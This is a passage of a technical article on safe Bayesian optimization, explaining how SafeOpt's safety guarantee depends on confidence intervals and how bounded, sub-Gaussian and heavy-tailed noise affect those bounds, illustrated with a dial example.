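# Safe exploration guarantees under heavy-tailed, bounded and adversarial noise

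## Safe exploration with noisy measurements

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by experimenting on it when some experiments would do harm. For example, a clinician looking for the spinal stimulator setting that helps a patient most has to avoid painful settings, and an engineer tuning a drone's controller for a quick response has to avoid settings that crash the drone. They can only learn how a setting behaves by using it, but they must not use a bad setting even once.

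Safe exploration algorithms start with a few actions known to be safe, measure their results, and expand outward only to actions that the measurements indicate are safe. Because the measurements are noisy, this evidence is statistical. The best algorithms come with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ (for example, 95 percent), the algorithm takes no unsafe action during the entire run. The proof depends on assumptions about the system and the noise.

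*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) formulated the problem in the way that most later work follows. A possible action x is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where f is an unknown safety function and h is a threshold fixed in advance. The algorithm receives a small seed set S_0 of safe actions. In each round t it picks an action x_t and observes y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t, where ε_t is noise. It must find good actions while keeping f(x_t) ≥ h in every round.

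In the guarantees discussed below, the safety limit applies to the true value f(x_t), so a low reading alone does not violate it. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, instead apply the constraint to the noisy value. Under their version, a large enough disturbance causes a violation however well the algorithm has learned f, and no choice of actions can rule this out if the noise is unbounded.

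Suppose a machine has a dial with positions x ≥ 0. Turning the dial up makes the machine do more useful work but reduces its safety margin, f(x) = 1 − x. The safety threshold is h = 0, so the safe positions are those with x ≤ 1. The operator doesn't know this formula, but knows that the starting position x = 0 is safe, assumes that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of dial (the true rate is 1), and has a gauge whose noise has scale R = 0.1.

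### From readings to an estimate

To judge an action nobody has tried, an algorithm must carry information over from actions somebody has. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how much: it is a function that is large when the values of f at x and x′ should be closely related. The popular squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2l²) with s the distance between the two actions, is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for actions many lengths l apart. Given t readings, kernel regression produces an estimate μ_t and a posterior deviation σ_t at every action:

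μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_{1:t}

σ_t(x)² = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_{1:t} is the list of readings, K_t is the table of kernel values between measured actions, k_t(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the measured actions, and λ > 0 controls the smoothing. The estimate μ_t is a weighted sum of the readings, but the posterior deviation σ_t depends only on where the algorithm measured. So one extreme reading shifts μ_t without changing σ_t.

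A Bayesian calculation gives the same two formulas. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of actions are jointly normal. If f were a draw from such a process and the noise were normal with variance λ, then μ_t(x) and σ_t(x) would be the mean and standard deviation of f(x) given the data. The safety proofs do not assume this. In *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) use the Gaussian process only to design the algorithm. They assume that f is a fixed unknown function, and the real noise need not be normal. σ_t therefore has to be multiplied by some factor to give an error bar, and most of the theory is about what that factor should be.

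For the dial, we can use the kernel k(x, x′) = 1 + x·x′, which generates the straight lines a + bx. After n readings at x = 0 with average ȳ, the formulas reduce to μ(x) = nȳ/(n + λ) and σ(x)² = x² + λ/(n + λ). As n grows, λ/(n + λ) approaches zero, but x² remains because readings at a single position give no information about the slope.

Each kernel comes with a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is the space of functions one can build from weighted copies of the kernel, together with a norm ‖f‖ that measures how complex a function is relative to that kernel. The standard assumption is that f lies in this space and that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known B. For the dial the norm of a + bx is √(a² + b²), so the true margin 1 − x has norm √2, about 1.41, and an operator who assumes B = 2 is on the safe side. (Real problems are rarely so transparent. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On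 Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, regard the norm bound as the hardest of the standard assumptions to justify from practical knowledge.)

A norm bound also limits how quickly f can change. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) uses this fact directly, bounding the difference between f(x) and f(x′) by ‖f‖ times a distance computed from the kernel. With the dial's kernel, that distance is |x − x′|, so B = 2 implies the operator's slope limit of 2. The original algorithm requires the slope limit separately, as a Lipschitz constant L with |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is a distance between actions.

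### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues' algorithm is called SafeOpt. In 2026, Stenger and colleagues still describe its method for finding the safe set as the most popular.

In round t, SafeOpt computes the interval μ_{t−1}(x) ± β_t σ_{t−1}(x) for f(x) at every action x, where β_t is the confidence multiplier. It then intersects this interval with those from all earlier rounds to get the lower and upper bounds ℓ_t(x) and u_t(x). For the seed actions, the lower bound starts at h because they are assumed safe. Intersecting the intervals ensures that the bounds never loosen and that certified actions stay certified. However, if an interval is too high in one round, no later measurement can bring the lower bound back down.

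Next comes the safe set. SafeOpt certifies an action x′ if some action x that it had already certified satisfies

ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

In other words, the lowest value of f(x) that the data allow, minus the most that f could fall between x and x′, must still clear the threshold.

SafeOpt measures two kinds of actions in the safe set S_t, expanders and maximizers. An expander is an action x whose upper bound is high enough that a good result could certify a new action as safe, meaning that u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside S_t. A maximizer is an action that could still turn out to be the best, meaning that its upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound in S_t. SafeOpt measures the expander or maximizer with the widest interval, updates the estimate, and repeats.

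In the original version, f is both the quantity to maximize and the quantity to keep above the threshold. That suits a patient's comfort, or film recommendations that a user must not hate. Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on film ratings and on spinal stimulation data from rats. Using one function for both purposes suits robots badly, because an aggressive controller can score well and still break a limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore gives the reward and each safety constraint its own function, and an action must pass the test above for every constraint. The dial is a problem of this type, with useful work as the reward and f as the only constraint.

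This example assumes that the operator repeats readings at a dial position until the half-width there is 0.2, and that the estimate happens to equal the true value.

At x = 0 the estimate is 1 and the lower bound is 0.8. A position x passes the test if 0.8 − 2x ≥ 0, so the safe set grows from the single point 0 to everything up to 0.4. The interval is widest at the far edge, so the operator goes there. At x = 0.4 the true margin is 0.6 and the lower bound is 0.4, which extends the safe set by another 0.4/2 = 0.2 on the dial, to 0.6.

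Further steps would reach 0.7, then 0.75, each closing half of the remaining distance to 0.8. At 0.8 the margin is 0.2, the lower bound is zero, and expansion stops, although positions up to 1 are safe. Sui and colleagues account for this limit by defining a reachable set, which contains everything that one could certify from the seed by learning f to within an error ε and applying the slope limit repeatedly. An algorithm that learns f only to within ε cannot certify anything outside that set, so SafeOpt is guaranteed to get within ε of the best action inside it, but the global optimum may lie outside it. For the dial, the reachable set ends at 0.8 when ε = 0.2 and closer to 1 when ε is smaller.

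Doubling the slope limit L from its true value of 1 added steps but did not change where exploration ended. Had the operator assumed L = 1, the first step would have gone straight to 0.8, and exploration would have stopped there. Assuming too small an L, however, certifies positions that the true value does not. With L = 0.5, the first step certifies positions up to 1.6.

Lipschitz constants are hard to obtain, and Berkenkamp and colleagues drop L in their practical version. This version treats an action as safe if its own interval lies above the threshold, and relies on the kernel to carry information from one action to another. They prove that it is still safe, but not that it explores the whole reachable set.

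### The confidence multiplier

The half-width, taken as given above, depends on β_t. If β_t is too small, the intervals miss f, and if it is too large, nothing is ever certified.

The multiplier must be large enough that the intervals hold for all actions and all rounds at once. If an interval has a 5 percent chance of failing in each round, independently of the other rounds, it has a 92 percent chance of failing at least once in 50 rounds. The algorithm also chooses each action based on past readings, so the noise influences where it measures, and a bound that holds only for an action picked in advance does not apply.

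The bound that most analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms now use comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan. Their condition on the noise is that it is R-sub-Gaussian given the past: for every real number s,

E[exp(s·ε_t) | everything before the reading] ≤ exp(s²R²/2).

This forces the noise to have mean zero and makes large errors at least as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The chance that one reading is off by more than u in either direction is at most 2·exp(−u²/2R²), which for the dial's gauge and u = 0.5 is about seven in a million. Under this condition, and with ‖f‖ ≤ B, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality |f(x) − μ_{t−1}(x)| ≤ β_t σ_{t−1}(x) holds for every action and every round simultaneously, where

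β_t = B + R·√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The B term covers the error that smoothing and gaps in the data would cause even if the measurements were perfect. The second term covers the noise, and it grows slowly as δ shrinks because δ is inside a logarithm and a square root.

The remaining quantity, γ_{t−1}, is the maximum information gain, which is the most information, in the information-theoretic sense, that t − 1 readings could provide about f under the Gaussian process model if they were taken at the best possible locations. It serves as a count of the independent things there are to learn, so repeating a reading adds little. For the dial with λ = 1, n readings at x = 0 carry ½·ln(1 + n) units of information, so the first reading contributes 0.35 and the tenth only 0.05. γ grows faster for kernels that permit more complicated functions, and these kernels therefore need wider intervals.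 In d dimensions, Chowdhury and Gopalan quote growth of order (ln T)^(d+1) over T rounds for the squared exponential kernel, and a power of T for the rougher Matérn kernels.

Suppose the dial has a stop at x = 2, and take B = 2, δ = 0.05 and eight readings at x = 0. The formula gives a multiplier of about 2.35, of which only 0.35 is due to the noise. But the theorem applies this multiplier to a posterior deviation computed with λ slightly above 1. That deviation is about 0.33 here, so the half-width is 0.78, which is wide for eight readings from a gauge with noise of scale 0.1.

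Fiedler and colleagues point to a better bound, which follows from results in a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. It replaces γ with a number computed from the actions that the algorithm has really measured, and it allows a smaller λ:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ)),

where K is the kernel table for the readings so far. With λ = 0.01 the same eight readings give a larger multiplier, 5.56, but a much smaller posterior deviation, 0.035. The half-width comes to just under 0.2, the value assumed in the expansion steps above. A multiplier means little without the λ that goes with it.

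The first SafeOpt paper used a far more pessimistic formula for the multiplier, the square root of 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ), and required noise that never exceeds a known limit. In this formula, B is a bound on the squared norm. For the dial, the formula gives a multiplier above 350 and a half-width above 12, which makes exploration impossible because the margin starts at 1.

Perhaps as a result, practitioners mostly ignore the formulas. Stenger and colleagues find that most applications set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 when they tuned a quadrotor. The range of settings included some that were certain to crash it, but they never tried an unsafe one in 30 flights with a linear controller. They note that a constant roughly corresponds to limiting the chance of failure in each round, which is weaker than limiting it over the whole run.

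Fiedler and colleagues measured how much a constant multiplier weakens the guarantee. They drew 100 random functions with RKHS norm 10, generated 10,000 data sets of 100 readings for each, and checked whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed to do so for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though this number varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and it measured at least one unsafe action in 2,862 of the runs. The noise in these tests was exactly normal, so heavy tails or other departures from normality can't explain the failures. The formulas require a multiplier above 10 here because of the norm alone. The quadrotor flights show that a constant multiplier can work on a benign problem, but they are not evidence of a guarantee.

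### What the safety proof assumes

With a proper multiplier, the proof that SafeOpt stays safe is short. It has three premises.

1. **Regularity.** The function f lies in the kernel's RKHS with ‖f‖ ≤ B, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance.
2. **Safe start.** Every action in the seed set S_0 satisfies f(x) ≥ h.
3. **Valid intervals.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains f(x) for all actions x and all rounds t at once.

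Suppose that the intervals are indeed valid in a given run, and that SafeOpt certifies x′ on the strength of x. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the slope limit from premise 1. The second holds because ℓ_t(x) is a valid lower bound (premise 3). The third is the test that x′ had to pass. So every certified action is safe, and SafeOpt measures only certified actions. Premise 2 justifies the first measurement and the starting value of the lower bound on the seed actions. The failure probability δ is counted once for the whole run because premise 3 covers every round.

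An algorithm with infinitely wide intervals would never violate the safety constraint, because it would never leave its seed set. Sui and colleagues also prove that SafeOpt gets within ε of the best reachable action after finitely many rounds, which requires the intervals to shrink as well as be valid. Any substitute for premise 3 must therefore be judged both on whether the intervals contain f and on how narrow they become.

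The user has to know premises 1 and 2 about the system. Premise 3 is a theorem that relies on premise 1 and an assumption about the noise. This assumption, the noise premise, is the one in question. In its standard form, the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known scale R. Tokmak and colleagues note that most safe algorithms of this kind assume this, with the same scale at every action, and that many applications violate it. Their examples include network delays, radar and lidar readings, and experiments on real hardware, where the scatter often depends on the setting under test.

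In the dial example, suppose the operator has reached x = 0.6, where the true margin is 0.4, and estimates the margin there by a plain average of eight readings with a half-width of 0.2. To certify a position beyond x = 1, the lower bound would have to exceed 0.8, so the average would have to be more than 0.6 too high. A single reading that is 5 units too high is enough, even if the other seven are perfect. For sub-Gaussian noise of scale 0.1, such a reading has a probability below exp(−1250), so the operator can ignore it. With a gauge that glitches once in a thousand readings, it will eventually happen, and the posterior deviation would not reveal the error because it does not depend on the values of the readings.

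## Which step of the safety proof depends on the noise

SafeOpt's safety proof depends on the noise only through its confidence intervals. Part of their width would be needed even if measurements were noiseless, and the sub-Gaussian assumption is used to bound the rest.

### Splitting the error

Let w_i(x) be the weight of the i-th reading in the estimate μ_t(x), so that the list of weights is w(x) = (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x). Since y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, the error of the estimate is

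f(x) − μ_t(x) = [f(x) − Σ w_i(x) f(x_i)] − Σ w_i(x) ε_i.

The bracket is the error that the same weights would give with noise-free readings. The norm bound B limits it. In the kernel's function space, f(x) equals the inner product of f with the function k(·, x), so the bracket is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − Σ w_i(x) k(·, x_i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of that combination. The square of this norm is

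k(x, x) − 2 k_t(x)ᵀ w(x) + w(x)ᵀ K_t w(x) = σ_t(x)² − λ‖w(x)‖²,

where ‖w(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The square root of the right-hand side is a reduced deviation, σ̃_t(x), and the result is

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ B·σ̃_t(x) + |Σ w_i(x) ε_i|.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) build all their error bounds on this inequality in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021) had already proved the identity behind it in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*. They showed that σ_t(x)² equals the largest squared noise-free error for a function of norm 1, plus λ‖w(x)‖², so σ_t already includes an allowance for noise.

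The term B·σ̃_t(x) involves no probability, so it holds for any noise, including noise that an adversary picks. Only the weighted sum Σ w_i(x) ε_i needs an assumption about the noise.

After eight readings at x = 0 on the dial, with λ = 0.01, every weight is 1/8.01 at every position x, so the noise part of the error is the same everywhere. At x = 0 the posterior deviation is 0.035 but the reduced deviation is only 0.001, so with B = 2 the noise-free part of the error is at most 0.0025. At x = 0.4 the reduced deviation is 0.4 and the noise-free part is at most 0.8, the same bound that the slope limit of 2 gives.

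### Five kinds of noise

The table lists five conditions on a single noise term ε, from the most restrictive to the least. The mean of ε is zero in every row. (Teutsch and colleagues assume that the user knows the mean and has subtracted it.)

| Noise | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | the size of ε never exceeds E | rounding on a digital display |
| Sub-Gaussian | the mean of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every real s | thermal noise in a resistor |
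| Sub-exponential | the mean of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²ν²/2) for s between −1/b and 1/b | errors in wind power forecasts |
| Finite variance | the variance of ε is at most τ² | log-normal noise, a model for company sizes |
| Finite (1+α)-moment | the mean of the (1+α)-th power of the size of ε is at most v, for some α between 0 and 1 | a power law: errors above u have probability u^(−1.5) for u ≥ 1 |

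Each class contains the one above it. Bounded noise with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with R = E. Sub-Gaussian noise satisfies the sub-exponential condition with ν = R and any b. Sub-exponential noise has finite moments of every order, including the variance, and finite variance implies that all lower moments are finite.

None of these steps works in reverse. Normal noise has no hard limit. A squared normal variable minus its mean is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. Log-normal noise has finite moments of every order, but the mean of exp(sε) is infinite for every positive s. The power law in the last row has infinite variance, though its moments of order below 1.5 are finite.

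The zero-mean assumption matters most for bounded noise. A gauge that always reads 0.1 too high has bounded error, but averaging its readings does not remove that error.

### How far the noise can move one estimate

Suppose for now that the operator fixed all the actions before taking the first reading, and that the noise terms are independent. The weights are then constants, and standard inequalities apply to Σ w_i(x) ε_i. Teutsch and colleagues use the following ones. At one action and after one given number of readings, the size of the sum is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

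- **bounded noise:** E·√(2 ln(2/δ))·‖w(x)‖ (Hoeffding's inequality). If the standard deviation is known to be at most τ, Bernstein's inequality gives the alternative τ·√(2 ln(2/δ))·‖w(x)‖ + (2/3)·E·ln(2/δ)·w_max, and the user can take the smaller of the two;
- **sub-Gaussian noise:** R·√(2 ln(2/δ))·‖w(x)‖;
- **sub-exponential noise:** the larger of ν·√(2 ln(2/δ))·‖w(x)‖ and 2b·ln(2/δ)·w_max;
- **finite variance:** τ·√(1/δ)·‖w(x)‖ (Chebyshev's inequality).

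Here w_max is the size of the largest single weight.

At δ = 0.001, the sub-Gaussian factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) is 3.9 and the Chebyshev factor √(1/δ) is 31.6. For the eight readings on the dial, ‖w‖ is 0.353. With noise of scale 0.1, the noise part of the half-width is 0.14 for sub-Gaussian noise, but 1.12 if the operator knows only the variance. The true margin at the starting position, x = 0, is 1, so the variance-only interval reaches below the threshold even there.

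For a plain average, Chebyshev's inequality can't be improved without knowing more about the noise. Consider a gauge that is exactly right in 7,999 of 8,000 readings and otherwise off by 8.9 units, upward or downward with equal chance. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance of a glitch in eight readings is almost exactly one in a thousand, and a glitch moves the average by 1.1, which is the error Chebyshev's inequality allows at that probability. An operator who wants a narrower interval for such noise has to change the estimate, for example by truncating extreme readings before averaging.

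Sub-exponential noise is much less of a problem than its position in the table suggests. Its extra term has the larger factor 2 ln(2/δ), which is 15.2 at δ = 0.001, but this factor multiplies the largest weight instead of ‖w‖. In an average of n readings, the largest weight is 1/n, while ‖w‖ is 1/√n. With b = ν and this δ, the extra term no longer matters from the sixteenth reading on, and the bound is then no larger than for sub-Gaussian noise with R = ν.

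### From one interval to all of them

The safety proof requires all the intervals to hold at once. The simplest way to ensure this is a union bound, which divides δ among the action-round pairs so that their failure probabilities add up to at most δ. With 1,000 actions, 100 rounds and δ = 0.001, an equal split allows each of the 100,000 pairs a failure probability of 10⁻⁸.

| Noise | Factor at 0.001 | Factor at 10⁻⁸ |
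|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Sub-exponential, extra term | 15.2 | 38.2 |
| Finite variance | 31.6 | 10,000 |
| Finite moment of order 1.5, single reading | 100 | 215,000 |

(The last row uses Markov's inequality, which gives the factor δ^(−1/(1+α)).)

A uniform bound widens the interval most when the tails are heavy. For sub-Gaussian noise, very large errors are so rare that dividing δ among 100,000 pairs widens the interval by less than 60 percent. The width depends on the number of pairs only through the square root of a logarithm. When only the variance is known, the width grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so the same division makes the interval 316 times as wide.

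Suppose the operator repeats readings at x = 0 to bring the noise part of the half-width there down to 0.2. This takes 10 readings with the factor 6.2 and 25 million with the factor 10,000. That many rounds would also require dividing δ further.

A dial has infinitely many positions, so one can't give each its own share of δ. Teutsch and colleagues instead cover the set of actions with a grid, apply the union bound to the grid points, and add a small term for the distance to the nearest one. If Z is the number of grid points, the multipliers in round t are

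√(2 ln(4π_t Z/δ)) for sub-Gaussian noise, and √(2π_t Z/δ) for finite variance,

where π_t = π²t²/6 divides δ over an unlimited number of rounds. A finer grid makes the added term smaller but increases Z. For sub-Gaussian noise a very fine grid costs little. For finite variance the multiplier grows with √Z, and Teutsch and colleagues warn that this easily makes it blow up. They suggest an interval that holds at one action at a time as a fallback, at the price of a weaker safety guarantee.

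The multiplier's growth with t is a second problem. The finite-variance multiplier is proportional to t, but ‖w(x)‖ shrinks no faster than about 1/√t when the operator repeats a measurement. Their product grows like √t, so extra readings widen the interval. Because SafeOpt intersects its intervals, its bounds would not loosen, but they would stop improving. An operator could avoid this by recomputing the intervals only after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... readings, which divides δ among far fewer rounds. The problem of a large Z would remain.

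### Experiments with the new bounds

For bounded and sub-Gaussian noise, the split gives narrower intervals than the standard bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis in most of Teutsch and colleagues' tests. They drew up to 1,000 measurement locations at random, with a squared exponential kernel, B = 5 and δ = 0.001, and compared the total area between the upper and lower bounds. The split gave a smaller area at every noise level and in one, two and three dimensions. With a linear kernel, the two methods gave about the same area.

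The split improves most on the standard bound far from the data, because the standard bound multiplies the whole posterior deviation by the noise multiplier even where the readings have little influence on the estimate. At x = 2 on the dial, after eight readings at x = 0 and with δ = 0.05, the standard half-width is about 11. The split gives a half-width of 4.2 with the uniform factor of 6.2, and 4 of that comes from B.

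Teutsch and colleagues also compared their bound with one that Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe published in 2021. The 2021 bound avoids the grid by limiting the noise part to ‖w(x)‖ times the Euclidean length of the vector of noise terms. With few readings, it gave a region up to 7.5 percent smaller. But the vector's length grows like √t, which cancels the benefit of averaging, so the 2021 bound gave the larger region as data accumulated.

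Their test with noise that is not sub-Gaussian is a simulated control problem. The system's one-dimensional state changes partly by known rules and partly by an unknown function, f(x) = exp(−x²)·sin(10x). The controller must keep the next state above a limit, using only inputs that the lower bound on f certifies as safe. The noise is chi-squared (the square of a normal variable), shifted to mean zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, while f reaches values close to 1.

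Teutsch and colleagues compared the bound tailored to sub-exponential noise with their variance-only bound and with a 2019 bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan that truncates extreme readings. The tailored bound gave an uncertainty region more than a hundred times smaller than the 2019 bound did. The regions from the other two bounds grew as data came in, and the variance-only region started smaller than the 2019 one but grew faster.

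With the tailored bound, the controller could find a certified input for some of the 1,000 test states throughout, and for 71.6 percent of them at the end. With either the variance-only bound or the 2019 bound, it could not find one for any test state at any point.

These "success rates" measure how often the controller could act, not how often it was safe. The methods also use different information: the tailored bound uses both sub-exponential parameters, the 2019 bound uses a limit on the size of f, and the variance-only bound uses just the variance. The variance-only bound failed because it has to allow for much worse noise than was present. The test therefore shows the benefit of knowing the noise class, at least for this one system. Because chi-squared noise is not heavy-tailed, the test doesn't show how any of the bounds performs under heavy tails.

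### Actions chosen from past readings

We have treated the weights as constants so far, but in safe exploration the weight on a noise term can depend on that same noise term. This is because each reading can influence where SafeOpt measures next, and the weight w_i(x) depends on all the measured locations, including those measured after reading i.

Suppose the gauge is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. The operator takes one reading at x = 0, accepts it if it is high, and otherwise takes a second reading and averages the two. The first reading therefore gets weight 1 if it is high and ½ if it is low. The average error is ½·(0.1) + ½·(−0.05) = +0.025, even though each reading is unbiased. The operator overestimates the safety margin on average, and so may judge an unsafe point to be safe.

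In *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026) report that a 2024 proof by Wang and colleagues appears to be wrong because it treats the weights and the noise as independent. The proof concerned GP-UCB, an algorithm that has no safety constraints and always measures the action with the highest upper bound.

The standard bounds address the problem with a two-step argument that uses a martingale, a running total whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value.

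The first takes the action x out of the noise term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|Σ w_i(x) ε_i| ≤ (σ_t(x)/√λ)·N_t, where N_t² = εᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ ε

and ε is the list of noise terms. N_t is the same for every action, so a limit on N_t gives valid intervals for all actions at once, without a grid. In the notation of Chowdhury and Gopalan, N_t is a rescaled length of the sum S_t = Σ ε_i k(·, x_i). This sum is a martingale, because SafeOpt chooses x_i before the noise ε_i occurs. The later actions, which caused the trouble with the weights, affect only the rescaling.

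The second step limits N_t in all rounds at once. Take any function g on the actions and multiply together the factors

exp(g(x_i)·ε_i/R − g(x_i)²/2)

for all readings up to round t. Given the past, g(x_i) is a known number. The sub-Gaussian condition with s = g(x_i)/R therefore says that each new factor has a mean of at most 1, so the product does not grow on average. The same is true after averaging over random functions g drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ, and this average works out to

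exp(N_t²/2R²) / √det(I + K_t/λ).

By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Taking logarithms gives N_t ≤ R·√(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by √λ gives the noise term in the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. (Averaging over functions takes care in infinite-dimensional spaces. Chowdhury and Gopalan use a double average, while Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, work through finite-dimensional projections.)

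This is the step of the safety proof that depends on sub-Gaussian noise. The random functions g take values of every size, so the proof needs a bound on the mean of exp(sε) for every real s. Sub-exponential noise guarantees such a bound only for s near zero. For log-normal or power-law noise, the mean is infinite for s arbitrarily close to zero, so the product can't be formed.

A weaker martingale argument still works if the noise has variance at most τ² given the past. Each new reading then raises the average of N_t² by at most τ² times the increase in ln det(I + K_t/λ). Over T rounds these increases add up to at most 2γ_T, where γ_T is the maximum information gain, and Ville's inequality gives N_t ≤ τ·√(2γ_T/δ) in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound still contains the factor 1/√δ but no longer depends on the number of actions. For a dial with a stop at x = 2, 100 rounds,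 λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the factor √(2γ_T/δ) is about 136, compared with 10,000 from the union bound, so much of the 10,000 came from the union bound and not from the tails. However, a factor of 136 still gives a half-width of almost 5 after eight readings, and the margin is 1.

### Whether the new bounds allow for this

Teutsch and colleagues name safe Bayesian optimization as a use for bounds that hold in all rounds, but their theorem, as proved, does not cover SafeOpt. They state in a footnote that they treat the measured actions as deterministic. One of their corollaries extends the sub-Gaussian bound to noise that depends on earlier noise, but its proof still treats the weights as constants. The theorem therefore covers measurements that follow a fixed plan, or locations drawn at random as in their first experiment.

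A better proof could not close this gap for every kernel. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, noted that the multiplier for fixed actions grows only logarithmically with the number of readings n, while the proven multiplier for adaptive actions contains √γ_n, which for some kernels grows like a power of n. They expected that a logarithmic term could replace √γ_n. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that for some kernels it cannot.

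The counterexample has two-dimensional actions and a kernel that is the sum of a linear part and a periodic part. The second coordinate of the action follows a schedule set in advance. The first depends in each round on the noise so far, in a way that pushes the estimate of the linear part away from its true value. The noise is exactly normal. The error at a point chosen before any data arrived then exceeds a constant times (B + R·√(γ_n/λ))·σ_n with probability at least 6/11, for all large n.

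This rules out the sub-Gaussian bound of Teutsch and colleagues for that kernel and that way of choosing actions, because √λ·‖w(x)‖ is never larger than σ_t(x), so their interval lies inside one with a logarithmic multiplier, apart from a grid term that a finer grid makes negligible. But the counterexample's rule for choosing actions uses the true f to work out the noise, which no real algorithm can do. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the same inflation can occur with a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone. A proof that SafeOpt is safe with the narrower intervals would therefore have to use something specific about the kernel or about how SafeOpt chooses actions, but the result doesn't show that SafeOpt would go wrong with those intervals.

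Takeno and colleagues avoid the problem for normal noise of known variance. They draw artificial noise ξ_t with the same variance as the real noise, use y_t + ξ_t to choose actions, and reserve y_t − ξ_t for the intervals. The noise in the two versions is independent, so the fixed-action multiplier applies to the second, but with twice the noise variance. This helps little here. The independence holds only for normal noise, so the method fails for heavy tails. A safe algorithm also has to use its intervals to decide which actions it may take, so its actions depend on the second version again.

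For bounded noise, some martingale inequalities use the variance and allow adaptive actions. Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025) prove one in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* and apply it to problems with yes-or-no outcomes. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) contains another, for noise with a known upper limit. Neither of these Bernstein-type inequalities covers noise assumed only to have finite variance.

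A remedy that works for any of the noise classes is to proceed in stages. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi describe algorithms, without safety constraints, that apply fixed-action bounds within each batch of measurements and restart the estimate for the next batch. In safe exploration, the operator would freeze the safe set during a stage, choose the measurements without looking at that stage's readings, and compute the new intervals from those readings alone. Measuring wherever σ_t is largest, as Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues do, keeps the choices independent of the readings because σ_t depends only on the locations. The drawback is that the intervals for each stage don't use data from earlier stages.

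The dial needs an interval only at each measured position, because the slope limit extends each result to neighbouring positions. Suppose the operator plans five stages, at 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and wants a half-width of 0.2 at each from a plain average. Dividing δ = 0.001 among the five intervals gives a factor of 4.3 for sub-Gaussian noise and 71 for finite-variance noise, so each stage needs 5 readings if the noise is sub-Gaussian and 1,250 if it is only assumed to have finite variance.

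## Heavy-tailed noise: truncating extreme measurements

For heavy-tailed noise, the mean of exp(sε) can be infinite, in which case the standard proof fails. One remedy is to discard every reading whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. The remaining readings are bounded, so the mean is finite again. However, this introduces a bias, because f(x) is the mean of all the readings at x, including the discarded ones.

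In *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019) applied truncation to kernel regression. They were looking for the best action without a safety constraint, but they proved an interval of the kind SafeOpt needs. They assume that the mean of |y_t|^(1+α), given the past, is at most a known number v, for some known α above 0 and at most 1. With α = 1, v limits the mean square of a reading. The assumption restricts the reading y_t rather than the noise ε_t, which matters a great deal for safety.

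### Truncated GP-UCB

Their first algorithm, TGP-UCB, changes GP-UCB in two places. After each measurement it compares the size of the reading with a level b_t and replaces the reading by zero if it is larger. It then computes the kernel estimate from the truncated readings with the usual formula, and widens the interval to cover the bias. The level and the multiplier are

b_t = v^(1/(1+α)) · t^(1/(2(1+α)))

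β_{t+1} = B + (3b_t/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

This is the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis with 3b_t in place of the noise scale R. With α = 1, the truncation level is √v·t^(1/4), so it doubles when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

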